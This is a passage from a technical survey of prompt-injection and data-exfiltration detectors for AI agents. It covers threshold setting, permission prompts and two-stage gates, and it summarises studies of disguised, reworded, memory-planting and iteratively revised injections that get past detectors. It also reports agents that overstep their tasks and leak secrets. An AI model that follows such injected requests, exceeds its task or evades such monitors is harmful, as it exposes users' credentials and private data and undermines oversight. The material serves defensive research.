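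A detector can have good average recall and still rarely catch one kind of attack. *Beyond AUROC* (2026) studied detectors of jailbreaks, which are attempts to make a model break its own rules. Some kinds of jailbreak scored well above harmless prompts overall, yet recall on them was below 20% at a 5% false positive rate. Changing a detector's reference examples to catch more of one kind could reduce recall on others. Developers of exfiltration detectors should therefore report recall separately for plain requests, statements, fake records and encoded data.

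False alarms also accumulate over a task. If an agent reads 30 tool results and the false positive rate is 1%, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 26%, assuming the errors are independent. *Passing the Test You Trained On* (2026), which re-evaluates injection detectors on tool results, reports both recall at a 1% false positive rate and the share of harmless tasks with at least one flagged result.

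### Setting the threshold step by step

The developer needs three separate datasets: one for writing the rules or training the weights, one for setting the threshold and one for testing the result. Pages from the same site or attacks from the same template can be near copies, and a random split can put them in different datasets. It is safer to keep everything from each site, author or template in one dataset.

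The threshold collection should contain the kinds of harmless items that the agent will handle, in realistic proportions. It should also include harmless lookalikes, such as injection tutorials, installation guides and legitimate login calls. If a realistic sample contains too few lookalikes to measure their false positive rate, the developer can collect more, measure the rate separately and weight it by how common lookalikes are in normal use.

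The next step is to set a limit on the number of alarms. If reviewers can check 50 alarms a day and the agents read 100,000 passages a day, the false positive rate cannot exceed 0.05%. Many more alarms are acceptable if the gate only adds a warning to suspicious passages than if it stops the agent.

The developer then scores the harmless items. With *n* items and a budget of *α*, the threshold is the *k*th lowest score, where *k* is (1 − *α*)(*n* + 1) rounded up. The gate flags any item that scores above the threshold. With 100 harmless items and a 5% budget, *k* is 96, so the gate would flag at most the four highest-scoring of them. This rule keeps the false positive rate within the budget on average if new harmless items come from the same mixture as the old ones.

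By the same formula, a budget of 0.1% requires at least 999 harmless items. With exactly 999, the threshold is the highest score among them, so one odd page can determine it. Several thousand items would give a more stable threshold.

The developer leaves attacks out of that calculation and uses them afterwards to measure how much recall the budget allows. If recall is too low, any threshold that raises it would exceed the budget, so the developer has to improve the signals. *PIDS-Bench* chose a threshold for DeBERTa with hindsight, using the harmless lookalikes themselves, and still could not get the false positive rate on those lookalikes below 15.5% while catching at least half the attacks.

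Finally, the developer freezes the threshold and measures both rates on new sources. Results often get worse at this stage. In *What Standard Evaluations Hide About Detectors of Hijacked LLM Agents*, a threshold intended to give one detector 80% recall gave it 68.2% on the test data. Choosing the threshold on the test data would hide such a drop. *Passing the Test You Trained On* chose its 1% thresholds on the same harmless items it was evaluating, and it acknowledges that this favours the detectors. Showing with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 harmless items without a single alarm.

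Once the detector is running, the developer can monitor it without labelling anything. When attacks are rare, nearly all alarms are false, so the alarm rate is close to the false positive rate. If the alarm rate suddenly doubles, the agent may be reading a new kind of document, or someone may be attacking it.

### How IBVS performed on outside data

Akinrele and Gowda followed much of this procedure when they tested IBVS, their hand-weighted score for override, spoofing and evasion signals. They trained several detectors on 694 prompts, chose thresholds on another 149 and tested the detectors on three collections from other sources. They repeated the training with three different splits of the data and averaged the results.

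The first outside set mixed harmful requests with harmless ones, so it tested whether a detector recognised harmful subjects rather than injections. The second combined injections with the harmless lookalikes from *NotInject*. The third was a larger standard injection benchmark from Qualifire. Half the items in each set were attacks or harmful requests.

The detectors ranged from TF-IDF, which weights words by how distinctive they are, to RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two small language models trained for the task. Another detector compared sentence meanings and used IBVS in uncertain cases. Akinrele and Gowda also tested the injection scanner from LLM Guard, a security toolkit, without training it on their data. The middle column gives macro-F1, the average of the two classes' F1 scores, each of which combines precision and recall.

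| Outside test set | Best macro-F1 | Best recall at 5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | DeBERTa, 0.75 | RoBERTa with IBVS, 58.8% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | TF-IDF, 0.81 | DeBERTa, 60.0% |
| Standard injections | Sentence meanings with IBVS, 0.73 | LLM Guard, 33.3% |

On every set, a different detector had the best result in each column. LLM Guard had the best recall on standard injections but, at the same false positive rate, caught only one of the 339 injections in the lookalike set. All the trained detectors did much worse on standard injections than on new prompts from their training sources. RoBERTa's recall at 5% false positives, for example, dropped from 95.7% to 30.8%.

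Adding the separate IBVS signals to RoBERTa helped most on the lookalike set at the strictest setting:

| Outside test set | False positive rate | RoBERTa | RoBERTa with IBVS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful and harmless requests | 1% | 43.6% | 45.6% |
| | 5% | 58.3% | 58.8% |
| | 10% | 63.0% | 63.3% |
| Injections and harmless lookalikes | 1% | 11.1% | 27.9% |
| | 5% | 34.8% | 44.5% |
| | 10% | 56.9% | 53.2% |
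| Standard injections | 1% | 10.0% | 11.8% |
| | 5% | 30.8% | 30.5% |
| | 10% | 47.3% | 47.6% |

The gain from 11.1% to 27.9% is promising but uncertain, because it depends on a threshold set by about three of the 339 harmless sentences, and RoBERTa's own result varied widely between the three splits. The gain disappeared when the model received only the IBVS total, with the result falling to 10.1%. This suggests that a developer should pass the individual signals to a learned model instead of adding them up first.

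The simpler detector, TF-IDF, caught 23.2% of the injections in the lookalike set on its own at 1% false positives. Adding hand-written flags for attack phrases reduced this to 1.1%, and adding the IBVS signals as well raised it only to 1.2%. The flags probably lowered detection because the lookalikes contain the words they search for.

These recall figures are also optimistic, because Akinrele and Gowda chose the thresholds behind them using each test set's own results. Their validation data contained only 41 harmless prompts, too few to set a 1% threshold in advance by the rule above. The thresholds they did fix in advance maximised macro-F1 on data in which 72% of prompts were attacks, a far higher share than an agent would encounter.

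### Calibration

A detector is well calibrated if its scores match the actual frequency of attacks, so that about 90% of the items it scores at 0.9 are attacks. Akinrele and Gowda suggest that poor calibration largely explains why detectors with a good AUROC had low recall at strict thresholds, though they did not measure calibration.

That explanation is doubtful. A common way to improve calibration is temperature scaling, which divides a model's raw score by a constant before converting it to a probability. For a detector with two classes, this changes the scores but not their order. Recall at a fixed false positive rate depends only on the order, so it stays the same. Calibration can explain why a fixed cut-off such as 0.5 behaves differently on new data, but temperature scaling cannot correct a detector that ranks harmless items above attacks.

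Calibrated scores also depend on how common attacks were in the training data. Suppose a detector learns from a set that is half attacks, and a score of 0.9 correctly means a 90% chance of an attack in that set, or odds of 9 to 1. If only one item in 10,000 is an attack in normal use, the same evidence gives odds of 9 to 9,999, a chance of roughly 1 in 1,100. A developer who wants to treat scores as probabilities has to correct for the lower attack rate.

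### Confidence scores that rank attacks but do not stop them

An injected instruction could make a model less certain of its answer, so low confidence might serve as a warning sign. Yao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Ranked but Not Stopped*, using models that sort news articles into four topics. They added text to each article naming a wrong topic, and counted a hijack when the model switched to that topic. Their monitor raised an alarm when the model's confidence was low.

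On four of the five systems, low confidence separated hijacked answers from clean ones fairly well, with an AUROC of 0.86 to 0.90. The team used 100 separate clean articles to set a threshold with a 5% false-alarm budget. On the three commercial or openly released models accessed through a provider, this gate missed 51% to 70% of the hijacks caused by a plain false note about the topic.

A simplified example shows how both results can be true. Suppose that of 100 clean answers, 95 have a confidence of 0.99 and five are between 0.50 and 0.70, while ten hijacked answers all have a confidence of 0.80. Each hijacked answer has lower confidence than 95% of the clean answers, so the AUROC is 0.95. But a 5% budget puts the threshold at about 0.70, so every hijacked answer passes.

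When the note also claimed that the wrong label was certain, the gate missed 99% to 100% of the hijacks, although the AUROC was still 0.70 to 0.79. Asking a second model did not help, because it chose the attacker's label in 99% to 100% of these cases. Yao and colleagues wrote the note without querying the models, so an attacker would not need access to the confidence scores.

The shares of missed hijacks are uncertain. For the plain note, the intervals for individual models ranged from 21% to 100%. The gate experiments also used only news classification, and the models were never told to disregard instructions in the articles. Yao and colleagues still warn that the same problem may affect any safety classifier that reads untrusted text and acts on its own probability. Google's Retrieved Data Classifier does this, comparing the probabilities of "yes" and "no" after reading the attacker's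 email. A developer should therefore measure such a classifier's recall at its working threshold, including on attacks that claim certainty.

### What the gate can do

The threshold determines how often the gate acts, and the response determines how much damage each mistake causes.

| Response | Where it fits | Cost of a false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| Allow | Low scores, or actions that cannot do much harm | None |
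| Redact | A secret or instruction that the software can remove while leaving the rest usable | The agent loses one value or sentence |
| Withhold with a notice | A retrieved passage that the agent can do without | The agent loses the passage but knows that something is missing |
| Ask a person | An unclear action that the user can judge | An interruption, and less attention for the next question |
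| Block | A likely leak that the task does not require | The action fails, and the agent has to find another way |

Replacing a passage with a notice is better than removing it silently, because the agent can otherwise treat an incomplete page as complete. The notice should come from the surrounding software and not repeat the suspicious text. A milder option is to keep the passage and add a warning. According to Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, the coding agent Claude Code does this when a scan of a tool result finds a possible injection, with a warning to treat the content as suspect and return to what the user asked for. A false alarm then does little harm, but a real injection still reaches the model.

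The same score can justify different responses, depending on the consequences of a mistake. Let *p* be the probability that an action is a leak, *L* the harm if it goes ahead and *C* the cost of wrongly stopping it. Stopping it is worthwhile if:

*p* > *C* / (*C* + *L*)

If a stolen credential would do 999 times as much harm as a wrongful block, the gate should stop any call with more than a 0.1% chance of leaking it. If the data is only mildly sensitive and the ratio is 9, the cut-off is 10%. This calculation needs real probabilities, so it doesn't work directly with a score built from hand-set points. A developer with such a score can still allow more alarms for calls that would do more harm.

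Whether the action can be undone also matters. *Shall We Approve?* (2026) compares approval systems for coding agents in a setup that rolls back any blocked command and gives the agent the reason for the block. That works for changes to local files, but sending data to an outside server can't be undone, so the gate has to approve or block the call before it is sent.

In the developer's case, the gate could withhold the hidden paragraph and let the agent summarise the rest of the page. It could allow the token in a login to the repository and block it in a call to any other address. If the call contained the developer's work email address instead of the token, it might be reasonable to ask the developer, because only they know whether the recipient should have it.

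### Asking a person

The value of asking the user for permission depends on how people respond. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97% of permission requests. Most of those requests are probably harmless, so the figure alone does not prove that people are careless.

The company also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6% of the time, while the automated check blocked the same commands 89% of the time. The refusal rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests. If the detector flagged 90% of leaks and people refused 13.6% of those, the gate would stop about 12% of all leaks.

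The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose, and Anthropic has an interest in showing that its automated check works. People might also give approval prompts more attention if they saw them only rarely. Even then, most prompts will concern harmless actions, because harmful ones are so uncommon.

Permission rules could reduce the number of questions by letting users decide in advance. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, compared three approaches with 113 people who did not work in software. One group allowed or denied each action. Another answered only the requests that a model had not approved automatically. The third wrote a rule ("allow", "ask" or "never") for each of four kinds of consequence: spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting something, and reading private information.

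All participants supervised an assistant through the same simulated day, during which it took 18 actions. Eleven were necessary for its tasks, and seven were excessive, such as reading private messages or posting that the user was travelling. The group with rules blocked 39.6% of the excessive actions, compared with 59.6% for the group that decided on each action and 53.9% for the group with the automated check. After adjustment for multiple comparisons, only the difference between the group with rules and the group that decided on each action remained statistically significant.

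The main reason was that 114 of the 140 rules (81%) were "ask". Under those rules, participants had to decide on 199 excessive actions and approved 133. Another 15 excessive actions ran under "allow" rules. The clearest example is private information, which no task required the assistant to read. A "never" rule would have blocked both such actions without hindering any task, but only 10 of 35 participants chose it. Among participants who saw a request to read private messages, 74% of those in the group with rules approved it, compared with 35% in the group that decided on each action.

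Part of that last difference may arise because people with a "never" rule did not see the requests. Yan also used four broad categories and a short simulation with no real accounts. The assistant exceeded its task without an attacker, so the study does not measure resistance to injection. Rules reduced the average number of requests from 18.0 to 10.9, but total time did not reliably fall once setup was included.

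For exfiltration, a developer can make more of these decisions in advance than an ordinary user can. The default could be "never" for sending credentials outside approved destinations, and "ask" only when the user has relevant information that the gate lacks. Yan suggests using repeated approvals to propose a narrower rule, such as allowing messages to one recipient but asking about new ones. The study also proposes a short countdown for reversible actions, so that the user has time to cancel. A countdown would be a weak safeguard against exfiltration because sending private data can't be undone.

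Rules based on consequences also need software that can identify those consequences. Yan built a classifier that labels tools from their names, descriptions and input formats. In a simulation of "never" rules, it failed to stop 14% of tools in the forbidden category and wrongly stopped 4% of the others. Sending low-confidence cases to the user cut the share of forbidden tools missed to 11% but raised unnecessary interruptions to 7%. Mistakes the classifier made with high confidence still got through, as they did with the hijacked news classifiers.

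### Gates with two stages

A gate can avoid many false alarms by using a fast check to find suspicious actions and a slower one to review them. Claude Code's auto mode, which replaces most permission requests, works this way. Anthropic says the agent's software first allows certain low-risk actions, such as reading files. A model then judges each remaining action with a single "yes" or "no", under instructions to block when in doubt. If the model blocks an action, it reviews that action again, this time reasoning step by step.

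Both stages receive the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the tool results or the agent's own explanations. This makes it hard for an attacker's page to influence the decision directly and prevents a hijacked agent from arguing for the action, but it also means the model can't check where a value came from. Anthropic also tried giving the model only the tool calls, which produced the fewest misses but blocked actions that users had plainly requested.

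| What Anthropic measured | First stage only | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless calls blocked, in 10,000 real calls | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Exfiltration attempts missed, of 1,000 synthetic ones | 1.8% | 5.7% |
| Excessive actions missed, of 52 real ones | 6.6% | 17% |

The second stage can only clear actions that the first has flagged, so it reduces false alarms but cannot catch attacks that the first stage missed. Of the 1,000 exfiltration attempts, the first stage missed 18 and the second wrongly cleared another 39, for a total of 57 missed attacks.

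Whether the exchange is worthwhile depends on how common attacks are. If one call in 10,000 is an exfiltration attempt, then for every 10,000 calls the second stage prevents about 810 wrongful blocks and lets through an extra 0.039 leaks. The second stage is therefore a good choice unless one leak is worse than about 21,000 wrongful blocks. If one call in 100 is an attempt, that threshold falls to about 200. A developer could therefore skip the second stage for calls that carry credentials to unfamiliar destinations, where attacks are more likely and leaks do more harm.

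The third row covers cases where the agent went too far while trying to help. The 17% is based on so few actions that the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 9% to 30%. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented.

When the gate blocks a call, it returns the reason to the agent, which can then try a safer approach. This makes false alarms tolerable. At a 0.4% false positive rate, a session with 100 calls has about a 33% chance of at least one wrongful block, and ending the session each time would make the product frustrating to use. After three blocks in a row or 20 in total, the software stops the agent and prompts the user.

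The retries also give a hijacked agent more chances to leak data. If each attempt had an independent 5.7% chance of getting through, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 16% after three attempts and 69% after 20. Repeated attempts at the same leak are not independent, so the real figures are probably lower. Even so, the miss rate for single calls can understate the risk for a whole session. A developer could end the session after one blocked attempt to send out a credential, but allow more retries for other mistakes.

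Anthropic has since added stricter rules for exfiltration. The check is designed never to approve sending code or secrets to an outside destination, even if the user asks, so users have to leave auto mode or run the command themselves. Before the agent uploads code, the check also looks at whether the destination is public, private or trusted.

The newer post also gives figures from Apollo Research, a safety company that inserted synthetic attacks into records of real coding sessions. After Anthropic strengthened the check, the check's miss rate fell from 12% to 7%. On attacks that Anthropic had never seen, the new version caught about half of those the old one had missed, but missed about 2% of those the old one had caught. The 7% is not comparable with the earlier 5.7%, because the attacks were different and included other kinds of harm.

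In another test, by Trajectory Labs, none of 720 injection attempts succeeded against three Claude models with auto mode on. Even without auto mode, the average attack success rate against the latest models was only 0.09%, so the result is better evidence that the models resist injection than that the gate stops it.

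## Testing the wording signal against reworded attacks

Most tests so far used fixed sets of attacks that nobody had adapted to the detector. A real attacker can learn how phrase lists and parsers work and leave out the commands that these tools search for. The wording signal would still work if agents ignored requests that aren't phrased as commands, because rewording an attack to avoid the detector would also make the agent ignore it.

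### The same leak in different words

In *The Framing Gap*, Rahman and Kim (2026) changed how a page presents a request while keeping its effect the same. Their agent has a secret in its context and instructions to send it to only one trusted address. The user asks for a summary of a web page, and the agent then takes a single action, either replying or calling a tool that posts data to a web address. The secret is a canary, and the tool is a mock that only records what the agent tried to send, so nothing real can leak.

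Each trial pairs a run on a clean page with a run on a poisoned one. The attack counts as successful only if the agent keeps the secret in the clean run and leaks it in the poisoned run, which rules out leaks that would have happened anyway. A summary never requires the secret, so the agent never has a good reason to send it.

The researchers started with ten kinds of attack, including direct orders, instructions hidden in HTML, claims that a newer policy applied, and urgent requests linked to a made-up IT audit. OpenAI's gpt-4o leaked no data in 200 trials. The smaller gpt-4o-mini leaked data in 10.0% of trials, and Llama 3.1 8B, an open model, did so in 19.5%.

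They then presented the same leak as routine data handling. Some pages described the secret as a value that a normal request had to include. Others gave the attacker's address a name that resembled the trusted one. The table shows the attack success rate for each version, with 20 trials per model.

| How the page presented the leak | gpt-4o | gpt-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No disguise | 0% | 0% |
| Login field | 0% | 85% |
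| Field that the data format requires | 0% | 50% |
| Integrity check | 100% | 100% |
| Rate-limit field | 10% | 65% |
| Configuration value | 100% | 0% |
| Address with a trusted-looking name | 40% | 100% |
| Address that looks like part of the trusted site | 70% | 100% |
| All eight versions | 40.0% | 62.5% |

The overall figures include the undisguised request. Without it, the averages rise to 46% for gpt-4o and 71% for gpt-4o-mini. The two models failed on different pages, so a developer can't use results from one model to decide which wordings are harmless to another. Three of the other four models showed a similar increase, the largest from 22.0% to 86.2% for Gemma 2 9B. Mistral 7B, which had leaked most often on the first ten kinds of attack, barely changed.

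Rahman and Kim removed the instruction to keep the secret confidential, to test whether the disguised attacks worked by getting gpt-4o to disregard it. The first ten kinds of attack still never succeeded, and success with the disguised versions rose only from 31.9% to 38.1%. That change is smaller than the difference between two runs of the same set-up, which gave 31.9% and 40.0%. gpt-4o seems to have ignored the overt requests because they were unrelated to its task, and carried out the disguised ones because they looked like part of it.

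The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of grammar, because a disguised request can still contain a command and the researchers did not run a phrase list or a parser on their pages. Their results show that an attacker doesn't have to ask openly for a secret, but they don't show how many of these pages a search for imperatives would have caught.

### How much depends on the exact wording

Rahman and Kim also wrote five paraphrases of each of the two most effective disguises and ran each paraphrase ten times on gpt-4o. For the integrity check, success rates ranged from 0% to 100%, with an average of 52% and a standard deviation of 45 points. For the configuration value, one paraphrase succeeded 70% of the time and the other four never did, so the average was 14%.

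An attacker can try several wordings and needs only one to work. For the integrity check, the researchers calculate a 96% chance that at least one of three randomly chosen paraphrases succeeds. Their figures fit a set in which two paraphrases always worked, one worked 60% of the time and two never worked. There are ten ways to choose three of the five, and nine of them include a paraphrase that always works. The tenth has a 60% chance:

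(9 × 1 + 0.6) / 10 = 0.96

The same calculation gives only 42% for the configuration value, because six of the ten choices include the one paraphrase that worked, and it worked 70% of the time. The 96% therefore applies to an attacker who already knows which of the two disguises works better.

An attacker who writes a new attack from scratch may succeed much less often. The researchers wrote 13 new pages, each with a new pretext for sending the secret, and ran each page ten times. None of the 130 runs leaked the secret, so the upper limit of the 95% interval for the leak rate is 2.9%. The researchers had predicted that some of these pretexts would work. In a follow-up with 12 of the pages, the agent never tried to send anything.

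Adapting a page that already worked was easier than writing a new one. Rahman and Kim took one successful page and changed only the name of the field that would hold the secret and the reason for including it. The agent leaked the secret in all ten runs with the original page. It also did so in 10 of 40 runs with versions that called the field an arbitrary identifier, although similar identifiers had failed on the new pages. A working page is therefore valuable to attackers because others can copy and alter it. A detector could compare retrieved text with the structure of known successful pages as well as their wording.

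Versions that called the field a credential leaked the secret in none of 20 runs. On gpt-4o, calling the field a credential seems to have protected the secret better than the instruction to keep it confidential. A detector that searches for words such as "password" or "key" would therefore miss the wordings most likely to succeed against this model, because they avoid those words.

All six models date from 2024 or earlier, so these rates are weak evidence about current agents. The researchers also tested their disguised pages and one new page on the ChatGPT product. They recorded no leaks in 48 trials, which is compatible with a true rate of up to 7.4%. They could not tell whether a newer model, a filter or stricter instructions explained the difference. They checked only whether the secret appeared in the reply, so the test did not cover leaks through tools.

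### Where indirect wording fails

Research on assistants with long-term memory includes newer models and seems to point the other way. Pulipaka, Hlebik and colleagues (2026), in *Hidden in Memory*, planted text in documents to make an assistant store a false fact about its user. They count an attack as successful if the assistant saves a memory with the meaning the attacker wanted. In one experiment, they varied the wording of the request. GPT-5.4 gave these results:

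| Label of the wording | False memory saved |
|---|---|
| Save | 97.5% |
| Urgent | 97.5% |
| Remember | 72.5% |
| Indirect | 8.3% |
| Note | 2.5% |

The experiment covered 1,800 cases across GPT-5.4, Kimi K2.6 and Claude Haiku 4.5. If the cases were split evenly, each figure in the table represents 120 of them, and the gap between "save" and "indirect" is far too large to be due to chance. Against GPT-5.4, an attacker who stopped using direct requests would have succeeded less than half as often.

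But grammar doesn't seem to be the whole explanation. The labels "save", "remember" and "note" can all begin a command, yet their success rates ranged from 97.5% to 2.5%. A plausible reason is that "save" names what a memory tool does, whereas "note" often introduces an ordinary remark in a document.

In the main experiments, the same attack could work poorly on one model and well on another. The team compared an attack that presents the false fact as part of a user review with a template that a program had refined over many attempts. With GPT-5.4, the review succeeded in 3.0% of cases and the template in 99.4%. With DeepSeek V4-Pro, the review alone succeeded in 79.0%. *When Malicious Instructions Persist (2026)*, another study of memory attacks, changed the position and style of the injected text and got average success rates of 59.6% to 73.3% on the OpenClaw agent. The results varied too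 much to rank the versions.

The attacker needs a persuasive request only once, to get the assistant to save a memory. That memory typically states something the user prefers or requires, such as a supposed wish to have exported files uploaded to a certain address. When Pulipaka and colleagues placed such memories in the context of agents working on related tasks, the agents acted on them in 60% to 89% of tests, depending on the model. A search for commands would probably miss the memory, so a detector has to inspect the document before the assistant saves anything, and treat a saved memory as retrieved content when the assistant uses it later.

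Wu and Lim (2026), in *Decision Hijacking*, tested the opposite change, adding the stock phrases that phrase lists search for. They used Jev, a model that receives a situation and a fixed list of actions, and returns a choice with a probability for each action rather than text. In 510 simulated cases, the latest tool result requested a harmful action, such as an unauthorised payment, and that action was on the list. They ran every case five times with each wording.

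| Wording of the request | Attacker's action chosen, of 2,550 calls | Change in its average probability |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 51 | |
| With a marker of importance | 56 | −0.006 |
| With an override phrase | 0 | −0.032 |
| Natural conversation | 34 | −0.006 |

Telling Jev to disregard its earlier instructions made the attack less effective. An attacker who leaves out such a phrase avoids detection by a phrase list and, with this model, is also more likely to succeed. Rewriting the request in conversational language slightly lowered the average probability of success.

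The effects are small because Jev rarely chose the attacker's action, whatever the wording, and the successful attacks came mostly from one attacker goal, sending out emergency services. The cases also involve direct harm rather than data theft. The experiment is better evidence of how override phrases affect one unusual model than of how often a chat agent would leak a secret.

### Grammar and fit with the task

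The results suggest that an injected request has to lead the model to take a particular action without looking out of place. This explanation fits better than grammatical mood, since the results would conflict if mood decided whether a request works. The overt requests to gpt-4o probably failed because they looked out of place. The indirect memory requests may have failed because they did not make clear that the assistant should save anything. The 13 new pages apparently had the same weakness, since the agent made no call. An override phrase makes a request more conspicuous without making the action clearer.

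Introducing a malicious request as directly related to the rest of the tool result made little difference in Wu and Lim's tests. It raised the average probability of the attacker's action by 0.003 compared with a neutral introduction of similar length, well below the 0.02 they had chosen in advance as the smallest change that would matter. The disguises that worked on gpt-4o instead gave the secret a role in an ordinary operation.

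This reading remains a hypothesis because the studies used different models, goals and definitions of success, and none varied a request's grammar separately from its fit with the user's task. A developer could do this with a canary by writing each request as a command and as a statement, and presenting each version both as a step in the user's task and as something unrelated. If grammar matters in itself, commands should succeed more often than statements in both settings.

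A detector should be judged by how often attacks both get past it and work on the agent. Suppose a detector protecting GPT-5.4 against the memory attacks flags direct requests but no indirect ones. If its recall on the direct "save" wording is 80%, 20% of those attacks would reach the model and 97.5% of those would succeed, for an overall success rate of 19.5%. Indirect wording succeeds 8.3% of the time, so the attacker would do better to keep using the direct wording. Switching becomes worthwhile once recall on the direct wording exceeds about 91.5%.

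Even then, the detector would have forced the attacker's success rate down from 97.5% to 8.3%. But on gpt-4o, the first ten kinds of attack never succeeded, so flagging them would not prevent any leaks.

### A separate judge

A detector can check what a page asks for instead of relying on its grammar. Rahman and Kim gave gpt-4o-mini a page and asked whether it contained an instruction to disclose, log, sign, encode or transmit a secret. As a judge, the model had no task or tools. It flagged the pages from the first table in all 80 checks and never flagged a clean page. When the same model acted as the agent, it leaked the secret in 62.5% of trials with the pages from the first table.

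The judge had two advantages over the agent. It only had to assess the page, and its prompt listed the behaviours to look for. To separate these, the researchers put a similar list into the agent's instructions, forbidding it to sign, encode, log, append or send the secret in any form. The disguised requests' success rate on gpt-4o fell from 31.9% to 0% in 120 trials. When the researchers kept the list but removed "in any form", the rate was 48.8%. The list evidently helped only when a broad clause covered whatever it left out, so a developer should not count on an agent to extend a list of examples by itself.

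Rahman and Kim call the judge's 100% an upper bound because they wrote its prompt for the attacks it would face. The list includes "sign", for instance, and the integrity check was one of the two most effective disguises. A general-purpose judge might miss that disguise, and theirs might miss a pretext that isn't on the list. They also did not try to fool the judge, which, like Google's Retrieved Data Classifier, reads the attacker's text.

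The 80 checks were also repeated readings of only eight pages, one of which had no disguise. Adding more pages would improve the test more than adding more readings. The false positive test needs harder material too, such as legitimate guides that tell developers to sign each request with a secret key.

### Style, language and page format

In *BrowseSafe++*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested detectors on a much larger collection of 38,675 pairs of web pages. One page in each pair contains an injection, and the other is the same page without it. This pairing prevents a detector from doing well by recognising the subjects or layouts that attackers favour. In 32,187 pairs, the injection came from a page that a working browser agent had read between September 2025 and September 2026. The team kept the text of the injection and rewrote the rest of the page to protect privacy.

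Exfiltration is the goal of 6,887 of the injections, which gives developers far more examples than the 13 Khodayari and colleagues found in their web search. The classic instruction to disregard earlier orders is the main technique in only 10.8%. Attempts to give the model a new role are more common, at 25.0%.

The team labelled 37,095 injections as explicit, 1,182 as indirect and 398 as stealthy. To find them, it first picked out pages with a classifier or a set of text patterns. It then asked three language models, twice each, whether a page contained an injection, and kept the page if at least four of the six answers were yes. The dataset leaves out indirect requests that these checks missed, so its 96% share of explicit injections is not a reliable estimate of how many attackers use explicit wording. The same process probably raises the recall of the detectors in the test, especially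 GPT-5.5, which was one of the three models.

The paper breaks the collection down by style and language but gives no detection rates by either, so it does not show how much recall a detector loses on indirect wording. In 24.4% of pairs, the injection and the page share no language, most often because an English injection is on a page in another language. That mismatch could be another weak signal, but a phrase list written only in the page's language would miss many injections.

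Page format did affect detection. Agents may read a page as HTML, as Markdown or as an accessibility tree, a simplified outline that browsers build for screen readers. The team checked that every injection was still present in each format, but recall on Markdown fell by 13.69 to 15.91 percentage points for injections that gave the model a new role, made claims about available tools or tried to replace the user's preferences. It fell by only 4.17 points for explicit instructions to disregard earlier orders. Unlike a blatant phrase, which remains recognisable without its surroundings, a subtler request may be suspicious mainly because of where it sits in the page.

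The table compares GPT-6 Astra, the best general model in the test, with BrowseSafe-Guard, a small detector the team trained on the page pairs. The recall figures are calculated from the published accuracy and false positive rates.

| Page format | BrowseSafe-Guard: recall | False positives | GPT-6 Astra: recall | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HTML | 98% | 1.35% | 97% | 14.32% |
| Markdown | 94% | 7.40% | 97% | 15.10% |
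| Accessibility tree | 92% | 5.77% | 96% | 13.82% |

GPT-6 Astra found nearly all the injections in every format but also flagged about one clean page in seven. The trained detector had a clear advantage on HTML and a smaller one in the other formats. Its false positive rate was more than five times as high on Markdown as on HTML, so a developer needs to measure that rate on the format the agent reads.

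Checking several formats can catch some attacks that a single format misses. GPT-OSS 20B, a small open model, caught 73.70% of attacks in its best single format and 87.68% when Chen and colleagues counted a flag in any of the three. But that rule also flags a clean page if any format produces a false alarm. A fair comparison would raise the threshold until the combined check had the same false positive rate as the best single format.

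The tests also support using a judge that is separate from the agent. In 74.15% of the cases where one of the 15 models followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page when asked only to classify it. GPT-6 Astra both flagged and followed the injection on 1.59% of pages, and Claude Sonnet 5 did so on 19.74%. "Followed" includes partial compliance, such as adopting a tone that only the injection had requested, so these figures overstate how often the models would have done serious harm.

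### Attackers who revise after each failure

A fixed collection of attacks, however large, contains only one version of each. In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) bypassed 12 published defences by adapting their attacks to them. Success rates were above 90% for most of the defences, although most of the original evaluations had found almost no successful attacks.

The nearest equivalent of the rewording experiment on 2026 models is a test that Chen and colleagues built from their collection. A language model first tries the original injection on an agent in an isolated environment. If the attack fails, a second model examines what the agent did, and the first model revises the injection's wording, formatting or position. The search stops after a success or 64 attempts.

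The original injections succeeded in 0.49% to 4.00% of 1,024 tasks, depending on the agent. After revision, the success rate rose to 30.66% against Claude Sonnet 5, 65.23% against GPT-5.5 and between 78.81% and 95.41% against five other agents. Attacks that had to change something in the agent's environment, such as its files or messages, succeeded less often, in 7.90% of cases against Claude Sonnet 5 and 28.52% against GPT-5.5. These lower rates are more relevant to an attack that makes an agent send an email.

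This attacker has more information than the author of a web page normally would, including the agent's response and which part of the goal went unmet. Someone who can run a copy of the agent could get much of the same information. The test also doesn't show whether the revised attacks worked because they dropped commands, since their formatting and position could change too.

Adapting an attack does not always make it much more successful. Wu and Lim had a program make 24 revisions using Jev's reported probabilities, and the number of successful cases rose only from 9 to 18 of 510. The program could choose only from 72 combinations of fixed additions and repetitions, so a freer search might have done better. Pulipaka and colleagues adapted their memory attack to a set of instructions designed to prevent it. The attack's success rate at planting false beliefs and preferences rose from 6.2%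 to 64.6% on Kimi K2.6 but stayed at 0% on Claude Sonnet 4.6.

The most useful comparison for detector developers is between an agent with a detector and the same agent without one. Chen and colleagues placed BrowseSafe-Guard in front of Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite and repeated the search on the same tasks. The detector checked each page before the agent saw it and substituted a notice for any page it flagged.

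| Attempts allowed | Attack success without the detector | With the detector |
|---|---|---|
| Original injection only | 4.00% | 1.37% |
| Up to 8 | 78.91% | 60.35% |
| Up to 64 | 93.55% | 84.18% |

The detector blocked 94.53% of the pages with original injections. But the revised attacks eventually succeeded in 862 of the 1,024 tasks, and in 848 of those the successful page had passed the detector. The detector also flagged 6.93% of clean pages. With it in place, the agent completed 91.21% of ordinary tasks, down from 97.85%.

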